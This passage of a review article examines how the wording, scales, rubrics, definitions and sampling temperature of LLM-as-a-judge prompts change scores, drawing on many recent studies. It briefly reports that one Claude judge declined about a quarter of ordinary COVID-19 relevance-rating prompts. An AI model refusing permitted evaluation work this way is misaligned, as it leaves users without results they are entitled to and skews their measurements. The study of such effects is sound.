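The last column uses a threshold of 2 points because Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a smaller loss unimportant in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Testing against zero would show very little. By the formula above, the expected loss is greater than zero whenever a judge's answers differ at all between two wordings, so a large enough study will always find an effect.

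The losses on preference and relevance pass the 2-point test only if the analysis treats all 25 judges as independent evidence. The judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to recur in the others. Allowing for this increased the uncertainty by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and neither loss then passed the test, though the true losses may still exceed 2 points.

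The loss on coherence was about three times the loss on factuality, but much of that comes from coherence's five-point scale, which gives a score more ways to change. When the researchers grouped the scores as high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3), the loss on coherence fell to 7.4 points, about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most scores that changed moved by only one point, but that still matters to a property manager who sends out every summary that scores 4 or more.

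Across all 25 judges, the median agreement between coherence scores under two wordings was 76%, so about one summary in four got a different score. Nobody had independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, but the five coherence instructions are so alike that differences in meaning are unlikely to explain this much disagreement. None of the five defines coherence, so they resemble the criterion of a user who types only "clear".

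The choice of judge mattered as much as the task. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 29.8 and the small Llama 3.1 8B lost 33.2. Newer models were not always steadier. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 points, although it ran at its default level of randomness while the other judges ran at the lowest setting. Larger models were not consistently steadier either. On factuality, the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen 3 lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points. The study includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies, so it gives limited guidance on the strongest current judges.

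Rewording can also affect whether the judge produces a usable score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 24.7% of the relevance prompts, which concerned COVID-19 research, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Among the prompts Sonnet attempted, the software could not read 33% of its answers under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. A tool that drops missing scores without reporting them would average over different sets of outputs for each wording.

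Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were hard-coded, although the paper described them as coming from published benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in the pairwise tasks, so a judge that always picked A looked perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. One factuality instruction reversed the meaning of "Yes" and "No", so judges that answered both wordings correctly appeared inconsistent. The new results also contradict the earlier version's conclusion that the task matters more than the judge. That conclusion was based on only three judges, all from Anthropic.

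### Five prompts for the same job

JudgeSense compares two short instructions at a time, while *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compares five longer judge prompts for each kind of evaluation. Many of these prompts include a rubric. One of the five already existed, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four as alternatives to it. People checked that the task stayed the same. Five judge models then scored outputs from 12 datasets, for 825 combinations of dataset, criterion, judge and prompt.

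Fleiss's kappa was 0.89 across five runs with identical prompts, but averaged 0.40 across five different prompts with the same judge. The paper's headline figure is 0.24, but that appears to include disagreement between judge models, so 0.40 is the better estimate of the effect of changing the prompt.

On graded criteria, the score from the original prompt matched the majority of the five in only 44% of cases. In another 41%, there was no majority to match because no score appeared at least three times. On yes/no criteria, the original prompt matched the majority 94.7% of the time. Kappa was still low for criteria such as whether a chatbot's reply is understandable, probably because most replies are (the kappa paradox). Unweighted kappa is also a strict measure for this study's ten-point scale, since it counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement.

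More seriously, some of the prompts differ in meaning. For overall quality, the original prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. One alternative lists coherence and informativeness, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A reply can easily deserve different scores under these prompts. Similarly, the judge decides under one prompt whether a reply is interesting and under another whether it is "captivating and interesting", which is a higher standard. Three annotators who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

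The results follow the same pattern. Kappa was 0.28 for overall quality, where the prompts name different qualities, and 0.69 for whether an answer is grounded in the supplied evidence, where all five prompts ask for the same thing. Subasic and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between subjective and objective tasks. That difference and the differences in what the prompts ask for probably both contribute, but the data can't separate them. The fall from 0.89 to 0.69 is therefore clearer evidence that wording alone matters.

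A smaller experiment, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), has a similar weakness. It gave two judges ten questions under two prompts, with 20 trials each. The preferred answer changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. But one prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, and when a judge is almost evenly split between two answers, the majority can change between sets of 20 trials even if the prompt stays the same.

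People in the Prompt Lottery study were more consistent than the judges. Ten annotators scored outputs under the same reworded instructions and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80 but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.63, so the size of their advantage depends on the statistic.

#### Changed scores and changed rankings

Rewording the judge's prompt can also change how models rank, which matters to a user who only wants to know which prompt or model is best. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models using one judge, five judge prompts and 100 outputs per task. For the correctness of answers to factual questions, the five rankings barely agreed (their average rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.18). GPT-4o ranged from first to third and a Qwen model from first to fourth. For overall quality on a set of everyday conversations, all five prompts gave the same ranking, even though individual quality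 scores were among the least stable in the study.

Whether changed scores alter the ranking depends on how far apart the models are. A model whose replies are much better will stay ahead even when many scores change by a point, but a few changed scores can reorder four models that answer factual questions about equally well. Such close comparisons are common among users who compare two versions of their own prompt, since the versions are often about equally good.

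#### Predicting and reducing the instability

The researchers found no reliable way to predict which rewordings would change the score. Pairs of prompts that a language model rated as closer in meaning did not produce more similar scores (correlation −0.11). Agreement also did not depend consistently on whether the prompt assigned the judge a role, how it laid out the criteria, or how long it was. Stricter instructions about the format of the answer seemed to improve agreement at first, but the effect largely disappeared once the analysis controlled for the prompts' other features.

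Using several prompts worked better than searching for the best one. On three datasets, scores from the original prompt correlated with human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, while scores averaged over all five prompts correlated at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Keeping only the scores on which most of the prompts agreed raised the correlations to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, but this method discards the outputs that are hardest to score, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. The researchers did not test whether five runs of a single prompt would have done as well.

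Because five prompts require five times as many judge calls as one, Subasic and colleagues also trained a small model to predict when the first score would match the majority. It flagged 85% of the cases that needed more prompts and let 69% of the others stop after one. They calculate that this reduces the average number of judge calls from five to about two, but their calculation assumes that the first score always matches the majority. On graded criteria, it matched in only 44% of cases, so the average would be about three calls.

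### Definitions that make little difference

Small changes of wording can move scores, but an older study found that rewriting a criterion's whole definition had little effect. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, wrote five descriptions for each of 11 criteria. For fluency, these ranged from a bare statement that it measures whether the text is fluent to a full definition with a description of every score level. The researchers damaged a thousand texts in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or swapping sentences, and measured how much GPT-3.5 lowered its scores.

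The pattern of score changes was nearly the same under all five descriptions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model relied mainly on the name of the criterion, which it already associated with something close to their definition. But detailed definitions helped with less familiar names, such as "non-hallucination". Human annotators responded more to the descriptions than the model did, and their judgements came closest to what the researchers intended when the definitions were detailed.

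This is consistent with the evidence that rewording changes individual scores, because Hu and colleagues compared averages over many texts, and individual scores can move in both directions while the average stays the same. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. But the study raises a problem for anyone who uses a common word in an uncommon way. If a judge relies mostly on the word "clear", a property manager can define it carefully and still get scores for whatever the model usually associates with clarity.

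### When the criterion is reversed

A stronger test is to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict reverses too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, judge answers by two other small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, against the original criterion and a reversed version. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

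Those figures suggest that the judge usually ignored what the criterion meant, but the individual outcomes are more ambiguous.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Met" on one, "not met" on the other | 168 | 322 |
| "Not met" on both | 824 | 646 |
| "Met" on both | 8 | 31 |

In nearly all the failures, the judge marked the answer "not met" on both the original and the reversed criterion, and some of those verdicts may be correct. Another language model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was reversed. But a reversed criterion is not always a strict negation. Suppose the original is "tells the tenant to check the deposit clause" and the reverse is "tells the tenant to ignore the deposit clause". A summary that never mentions the deposit fails both. Only a strict negation,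 such as "does not tell the tenant to check the deposit clause", guarantees that exactly one of the two is met.

The difference between 16.8% and 32.2% is also weak evidence of how closely the judge followed the criteria. A reversal requires exactly one "met" in a pair of verdicts, and only 184 of the 2,000 verdicts on Gemma's answers were "met", so the reversal rate could not have exceeded 18.4%. The judge marked Llama's answers "met" about twice as often, so more reversals were possible.

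The answers judged to meet both criteria are better evidence, because an answer should not satisfy a criterion and its opposite. There were 8 and 31 of these, close to the roughly 7 and 29 expected from the same numbers of "met" verdicts if the judge's two verdicts on each answer were unrelated. The results therefore give no sign that the judge connected the reversed criterion with the original.

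Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. It judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. This result does not depend on how anyone reversed a criterion, and it suggests that the judge is barely fit for the task. However, some of the answers may have been faulty despite a manual check, and some of the judge's errors were probably noise because it ran with fairly high randomness.

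The reversal rates should not be applied to current models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran a simpler test on seven judges, most of them much newer. They kept the criterion but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. A judge that kept giving the same numbers despite the new labels would have matched its original scores only where it gave a 3. On a set of summaries, GPT-5.4 matched its original scores 81.9% of the time, close to its repeat agreement of 86.2%. Gemma 4 31B matched 80.8%, but its repeat agreement was 97.7%, so the reversal lowered its agreement by about 17 points.

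These judges clearly used the new labels, though rarely as well as they should have. The loss exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset. Following a relabelled scale is also easier than applying a reversed medical criterion. The test therefore suggests that newer models are unlikely to ignore the rubric entirely, but it doesn't show how well they handle a change in the criterion itself.

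A judge can be too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges that decide whether an AI agent has followed a safety policy. Their verdicts changed about as much after cosmetic rewrites of the policy as after real changes to what it required. Most of the four were small, inexpensive models, but the result also held for one much larger judge.

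Users can check whether a judge is too sensitive to rewording and whether it misses negation with the same batch of outputs. A property manager could score fifty summaries on "mentions the notice period", then on a reworded version, and then on "does not mention the notice period". The rewording should change almost no verdicts, and the negation should change almost all of them. Keeping the rubric's wording fixed would hide the sensitivity to rewording and wouldn't help the judge handle negation.

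## Do scales, examples and level of detail change the score?

After settling on the wording of a criterion, a user still has to choose a scale, how much to explain, and whether to show the judge examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied all three with ten recent models as judges. Most designs produced nearly the same scores, but a few ordinary-looking choices changed the scores considerably.

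In one task, ten judge models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. The shortest prompt contained only the instruction and the scale. A longer one added detail and three examples, and the longest also described the score levels, set out principles and steps for scoring, and gave more examples. The scale ran from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Combining the three prompts, four scales and ten models gave 120 designs. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 people for sentiment or 15 for toxicity.

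Judges' average scores typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone moved average toxicity scores by up to 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of this effect. When that scale was excluded, changing the scale made an average difference of only 0.07 points.

The scale from -3 to 3 has seven whole numbers, as does the scale from 1 to 7, so the number of levels cannot be the cause. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that zero reads as "neutral". A judge that gives a harmless sentence 0 because it isn't toxic has put it in the middle of the scale, and converting the score to the 1 to 7 scale turns it into a 4. The effect shrank when the prompt explained what the numbers meant. Negative numbers suit a quality with two opposite sides, such as sentiment, better than one that runs from none to a lot, such as toxicity.

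### Coarse, fine and odd scales

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 numerical ranges with one judge, GPT-5 mini, and kept the rest of the evaluation the same. They converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100 and counted how many differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0–5 scale. Across six benchmarks, their counts work out to 9.6% of scores for a 0–10 scale, 10.7% for 0–100, and 24.0% for the unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48.

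Averaged over all the alternative ranges, 19.9% of scores moved that far on tasks that call for judgement, such as rating a piece of writing, and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But scores moved more often on competition mathematics (14.6%) than on the open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard (9.9%). Some of the movement is presumably ordinary variation between runs. Kim and colleagues report results for the range of 0.74 to 1.48 from two experiments, and 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved in one and 13.8% in the other, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

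Many users have to choose between scales of 5, 10 and 100 points. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six judge models score the same 150 items on all three scales. The judges' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale, followed by 0–100 and then 0–10, although the best scale differed between benchmarks. The number of levels can't explain this order, since 0–10 has fewer points than 0–100 but agreed less well, and everyone could use fractions on every scale.

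Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that finer scales came closer to the human ratings. Their 0–1 and 0–100 scales had an average error of 0.44 points per sentence, against 0.55 for their two seven-level scales. But the comparison favours fine scales for two reasons. The human ratings were averages, often fractions such as 3.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers cannot match, and one of the seven-level scales was the troublesome −3 to 3 scale.

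Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared scales with a method from educational testing. Item response theory assumes that every output has an underlying quality, $\theta$, and estimates it from the scores. Reliability is then the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects differences between outputs, not uncertainty about each one:

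$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

Seven judges scored chatbot replies using one prompt and three trivial variants of it, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Reliability for naturalness, coherence and engagingness ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, and it rose for every judge on all three criteria. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

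Reliability in this sense rises whenever a judge repeats finer distinctions across variants, even if a person would not make them. Five levels is a reasonable default on this evidence, but a user who only needs to accept or reject summaries has no reason to add levels.

### Longer prompts and stricter judges

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other task, the judges decided whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were right, and the prompt included the verified answer. Combining three levels of prompt detail, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models gave 60 designs. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, no design fell below 92.7%, and all 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. Changing the level of detail altered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A user whose judge compares outputs with a known answer can therefore worry much less about prompt design.

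The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated because the judges' own verdicts helped determine the correct labels. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, so a mistake that nearly every judge made would count as a right answer. This rule set 553 of the 600 labels.

The prompt's level of detail had a larger effect on the kind of mistake judges made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes an output that should fail. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

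The 29-point drop is in the share of errors that are wrong passes, not in the pass rate. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of them would be wrong passes and 4 wrong fails. With the longest, about 11 would be wrong passes and 10 wrong fails, so the judge would pass about 12 fewer answers, or 2% of the total. That could still decide a comparison between two similar models if someone scored one with the short prompt and the other with the long one. Verdicts were far less stable on the 47 answers on which the designs disagreed most, and a change in prompt detail flipped 17.5% of those verdicts.

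Detailed instructions can also make a judge steadier. When Choi and colleagues expanded their prompts, most judges became less sensitive to typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. On their sensitivity index, where lower is better, GPT-4o fell from 0.28 to 0.10 when judging naturalness, but Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.33 to 0.44.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found this kind of reversal in a larger experiment. They crossed nine prompting strategies with four open models, 27 languages and four tasks, and collected over a million scores from 1 to 5. The strategies included adding examples, assigning the judge a role, and asking for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. Their interaction accounted for a further 5.6%, because the same strategy affected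 different judges' scores differently.

Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Part of Gemma's rise occurred because it gave unusually low scores under the plain English prompt and higher ones under every other strategy. Higher scores don't make a model a better judge, but the two models also differed in how well they matched human ratings of translations into African languages. With translated instructions, Gemma had its highest correlation with those ratings (0.455) and Aya had its lowest (0.219). A prompt template recommended because it works for one judge may therefore make another judge worse.

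### One overall score or one per criterion

A judge can give an output one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. Separate scores show where the output fell short. With only an overall score, readers can't tell how much each criterion counted.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two approaches on school essays and on instruction following. Their judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. They measured the judges' agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which compares how often two sets of scores put a pair of texts in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders. Some results for one of the three essay tasks follow.

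| Judge and criterion | All criteria in one prompt | One prompt per criterion | One prompt per criterion, with added context and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4o, word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Llama, ideas | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Llama, word choice | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |

GPT-4o improved much more when given the context and examples (a good, a middling and a poor essay) than when it scored the criteria separately. The same additions made no difference to Llama's scoring of ideas and made its scoring of word choice significantly worse. Even with separate scoring, context and examples, GPT-4o only matched the level Llama had reached on ideas without them. Llama did benefit on another essay task, where its agreement on content rose from 0.680 to 0.694, so the value of examples depends on the task even for the same judge.

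Separate prompts made a much bigger difference for instruction following, where the rubric broke each instruction into yes/no questions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one prompt and 0.464 when it answered them one at a time. In a single prompt, it tended strongly to answer "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to something like confirmation bias, in which earlier answers influence later ones. Adding examples raised agreement only to 0.471, perhaps because they came from other instructions and answered other questions.

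These results don't show that separate scores are better than an overall score. On the other two essay tasks, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people's overall scores at 0.695 and 0.629, higher than its agreement on any single criterion. The comparison is loose because different people gave the overall ratings and the ratings by criterion, and they used different rubrics. For example, raters scored spelling and punctuation under one rubric but were told to ignore them under the other. People's overall ratings agreed with the ratings by criterion at only 0.59 to 0.68. A property manager who replaces "overall quality" with four separate criteria should therefore expect some summaries to change rank even if the judge makes no mistakes.

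### Changed verdicts behind a steady average

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how far such choices affect a comparison between models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. Yorke kept the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts and varied three things in the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1: whether the criteria were the benchmark's own or a set that put accuracy first, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether the instructions described the task as coding assistance.

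Yorke ran all eight combinations at least twice to measure the ordinary variation between runs, and the last column of the table gives the changes beyond that variation. A score above 50 means GPT-4.1 mini is ahead, and it scored 53.45 with the default instructions.

| Change to the default instructions | Change in average score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
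| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give only the verdict | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Putting accuracy first changed many verdicts but hardly moved the average, because changes favouring one model nearly cancelled out those favouring the other. A user who puts accuracy first has asked for a different standard and would want some of these changes. The task description had its clearest effect on the mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong.

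When the judge gave only its verdict, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, but the winner reversed on just 4.0% of prompts. The missing reasoning may not be the only cause, because this version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Its verdicts changed less often on a rerun (5.6%, compared with 21.2% under the default).

The experiment compared only two models, so it can show a change of leader but not how a longer ranking would change. GPT-4.1 mini led under the default instructions and fell just behind, at 49.36, when the judge gave only its verdict. Yorke deliberately picked a close pair, so a reversal was more likely than for most pairs. Yorke also ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models using the benchmark's published results. Three runs with identical default instructions put it 11th, 7th and 11th, so a four-place shift under new instructions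 would not show that the instructions caused it.

### Which part of a rubric does the work

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed parts of the rubric to see which parts kept judges consistent. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They graded with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, then with neither. Lin measured agreement between the judges with the strict form of the intraclass correlation.

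| What the judge received with the question and the answer | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference as long as the official answer remained. Without the official answer, average scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The scores of good and bad answers stayed as far apart as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but the gap shrank to about a third of its former size on questions that only the official answer could settle. Judges who had the official answer apparently only needed to compare each answer with it, which takes little interpretation.

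These details about individual questions come from the five questions where answers differed enough in quality to measure. No human examiner graded the answers, so the study shows that the scores were consistent, but not that they were right.

Any answer about the amount of the deposit that differs from the official one is wrong, but a criterion of taste, such as clarity, has no official answer. The tenant could give the judge an example of a summary he finds clear, but a judge that scored summaries by their resemblance to it would penalise one that was just as clear in a different order and different words.

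The examining boards publish no official answers for Lin's writing tasks. The judges' scores for essays by six model configurations differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges used a 26-level rubric or no rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Only human raters could determine which.

Criteria matter more when the task is open-ended. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed parts of the judge prompt on a benchmark of varied tasks with handwritten criteria. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's scores, averaged over five runs, followed human scores, and how well the runs agreed with one another.

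| Judge prompt | Correlation with people | Agreement between runs (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 |

Here, removing the criteria did more harm than removing the reference answer. This does not contradict Lin, who measured agreement between judges on questions that mostly had one right answer. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell by more than a quarter when it had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but its agreement with itself barely changed.

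Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the lowest and highest of five scores worked about as well as describing all five. The property manager could write a shorter rubric and use the time saved to say exactly what separates an unacceptable summary from an excellent one.

### When a definition changes the verdict

In the older study by Hu and colleagues, longer definitions of familiar qualities such as fluency made little difference to GPT-3.5's average scores. A definition can matter far more when a criterion's name has several plausible meanings. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used language models to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. Gemini and Grok first scored the parties given only the meanings of each scale's two ends, then again with written definitions. The 376 scores changed by 1.79 points on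 average, and 19% changed by three points or more.

One of the largest score changes was for Likud, an Israeli party, on a scale of commitment to liberal democracy. Without a definition, a model gave it +4, citing its participation in elections. With a definition that also counted a party's conduct in power, the score fell to −3.

Gara regards this as a correction because it brought the score into line with the other models' scores and with the party's record in office. The average gap between Gemini and Grok also narrowed, from 2.81 to 2.50 points, once they had the definitions. Gara argues that definitions that shifted scores in an arbitrary direction would not have narrowed the gap.

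The argument rules out only some kinds of steering. A definition that required a score of −3 for every party that has ever governed would produce perfect agreement on those parties, but it would still be arbitrary. Gara accepts that agreement could reflect either a more accurate reading or a shared response to the rubric. The only check that did not come from a language model was Gara's own scores, and Gara had also written the definitions.

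A change to a private rubric is a correction if it makes the rubric closer to what its author meant. If a property manager has always used "clear" to mean that a summary leaves no doubt about what each side owes, adding that definition is a correction, even if it lowers the score of a summary that the tenant likes. If the manager sees a favourite prompt lose and then redefines "clear" until it wins, the manager is steering the result. Presenting the new scores to tenants simply as "clarity" would mislead them, because they would read the word in their own way.

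The same edit to the rubric could be either, and the scores alone cannot show which. The manager could grade a few summaries before writing the definition, then check whether the definition moves the judge's scores towards those grades. Some later revision is legitimate, because people also work out what they mean by reading outputs. Hiding which prompt produced each summary during that revision would make it harder to favour one prompt, even by accident.

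Some definitions cannot be made precise without taking a side. Nine models scored Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew and replaced the Syrian government, on its stance towards "the regime". Five gave it −9 or −10 and four gave it between +7 and +8. Models on both sides cited the same facts but disagreed about whether "the regime" meant the old government or the new one. One more sentence in the definition would have made the scores agree, but it would have had to specify which government counted as the regime. Gara considered that a political judgement and published the score as a range.

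## Does a repeated evaluation give the same result?

Even with a rubric's wording, scale and definitions fixed, a judge can score the same summaries differently on a second run. Published figures for this consistency range from almost perfect to poor, and differences between the studies explain much of that range.

### Why identical input can get different scores

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, including every possible score, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

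$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Random sampling mostly affects the scores of borderline outputs. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge has a 60% chance of giving a rental summary a 4 and a 40% chance of giving it a 3. At 0.7, a common setting, the chance of a 4 is 64%, and two runs agree 54% of the time. At 0.1, the chance of a 4 is 98%, and two runs agree 97% of the time. If the judge has a 99% chance of giving an obviously good summary a 5, its runs will nearly always agree at any of these settings.

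Some randomness often remains at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the most probable next word. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable words the software picks. If the judge writes an assessment before its score, one different word near the start can lead to a different assessment and a different score.

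Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had judges score school essays repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and at zero to measure how much of the variance between runs comes from sampling. The share ranged from 38% to 100%, depending on the judge. At temperature zero, one judge gave the same scores every time, but 39% to 56% of the variance remained for the mid-priced and expensive models.

That remaining variance can still be small in absolute terms. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a study of fine-tuning, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 short texts from 0 to 10 three times at temperature zero, and 94% of the scores were the same every time. Raising the temperature to 0.3 moved scores by only 0.21 points on average.

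### Why the studies seem to disagree

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reported much lower consistency in *Rating Roulette*. They ran each of three open models as a judge three times, with identical prompts and settings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary consistent with its source? (yes/no) | 0.326 | 0.628 | 0.788 |
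| Which chatbot did better on MT-Bench? (A, B or tie) | 0.265 | 0.507 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Consistency also depended on the criterion. When the judges rated news summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were inconsistent on fluency. Skewed scores, which lower alpha, may partly explain the fluency result.

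The essay audit gives a much better impression. Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance, had 12 judges from four companies score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. The measure of consistency was dependability, the share of the variance in a judge's scores that reflects differences between essays when the user averages $k$ runs:

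$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}/k}$$

Nine judges reached the target of 0.80 with a single run. The other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two.

Yes/no verdicts on separate criteria can be more consistent still. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had GPT-5.5 decide three times whether answers met the criteria in medical and science rubrics. Two verdicts on the same answer and criterion matched 94.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Agreement was lower, at 88.9%, on criteria that 10% to 90% of the answers met, where the verdict was harder to guess in advance.

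The essay judges ran at temperature 0.7 and those in *Rating Roulette* at 0.6, so temperature does not explain why the essay judges were so much more consistent. The choice of metric does not fully explain it either. Alpha corrects for chance and percent agreement doesn't, but GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.87 also corrects for chance and is higher than any alpha in the table.

The choice of model clearly matters, because Qwen's alpha on the yes/no task was more than twice Llama's. The task and the statistic probably matter a great deal too, since Llama 3.3 70B, a close successor to the least consistent judge in the table, was among the nine models that needed only one run in the essay audit.

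On MT-Bench, a judge chooses between two answers. If they are about equally good, a slight change in its assessment can reverse its choice. The essay judges marked five separate skills, and the marks add up to a total between 0 and 1,000, so moving one mark by one step changes the total by only 40 points.

The essays also varied widely in quality, which raises both dependability and the intraclass correlation. Across the audit, the standard deviation was about 117 points between essays on the same topic and about 43 between repeated scores for one essay. Dependability for a single run is then $117^2/(117^2+43^2)$, or 0.88. If the essays had varied half as much, with the same judge and the same noise, dependability would have been only 0.65. A user who compares two versions of a prompt usually has outputs of fairly similar quality, so the audit's figures probably overstate how dependable the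 scores would be for that comparison.

Reasoning before the verdict may also add variation. The MT-Bench judges had to give an explanation first, whereas the essay judges returned only marks and GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off. In Yorke's experiment on Arena-Hard, verdicts changed less often on a rerun when the judge gave no reasoning. However, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that telling Llama to reason step by step hardly affected its alpha on the yes/no task (0.322, against 0.326 without the instruction). No study varied the model, task, temperature and statistic one at a time, so the contribution of each to the gap is unknown.

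The ranking of answers can change between evaluations even when verdicts on single criteria rarely do. If each of ten criteria has a 94.9% chance of getting the same verdict twice, and the changes are independent, all ten verdicts will match in $0.949^{10}$, or 59%, of cases. Yazdani and colleagues added up the rubric points for each answer and found that 70.6% of pairs with different totals stayed in the same order when GPT-5.5 judged them again. A model had written several answers to each prompt, so many were about equally good and one changed verdict could reverse their order.

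### Why more runs do not remove bias

Averaging several runs makes a score steadier, but it doesn't correct a judge that is always too strict. If a judge's average error on an output is $b$ and the variance between its runs is $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on that output after averaging $k$ runs is

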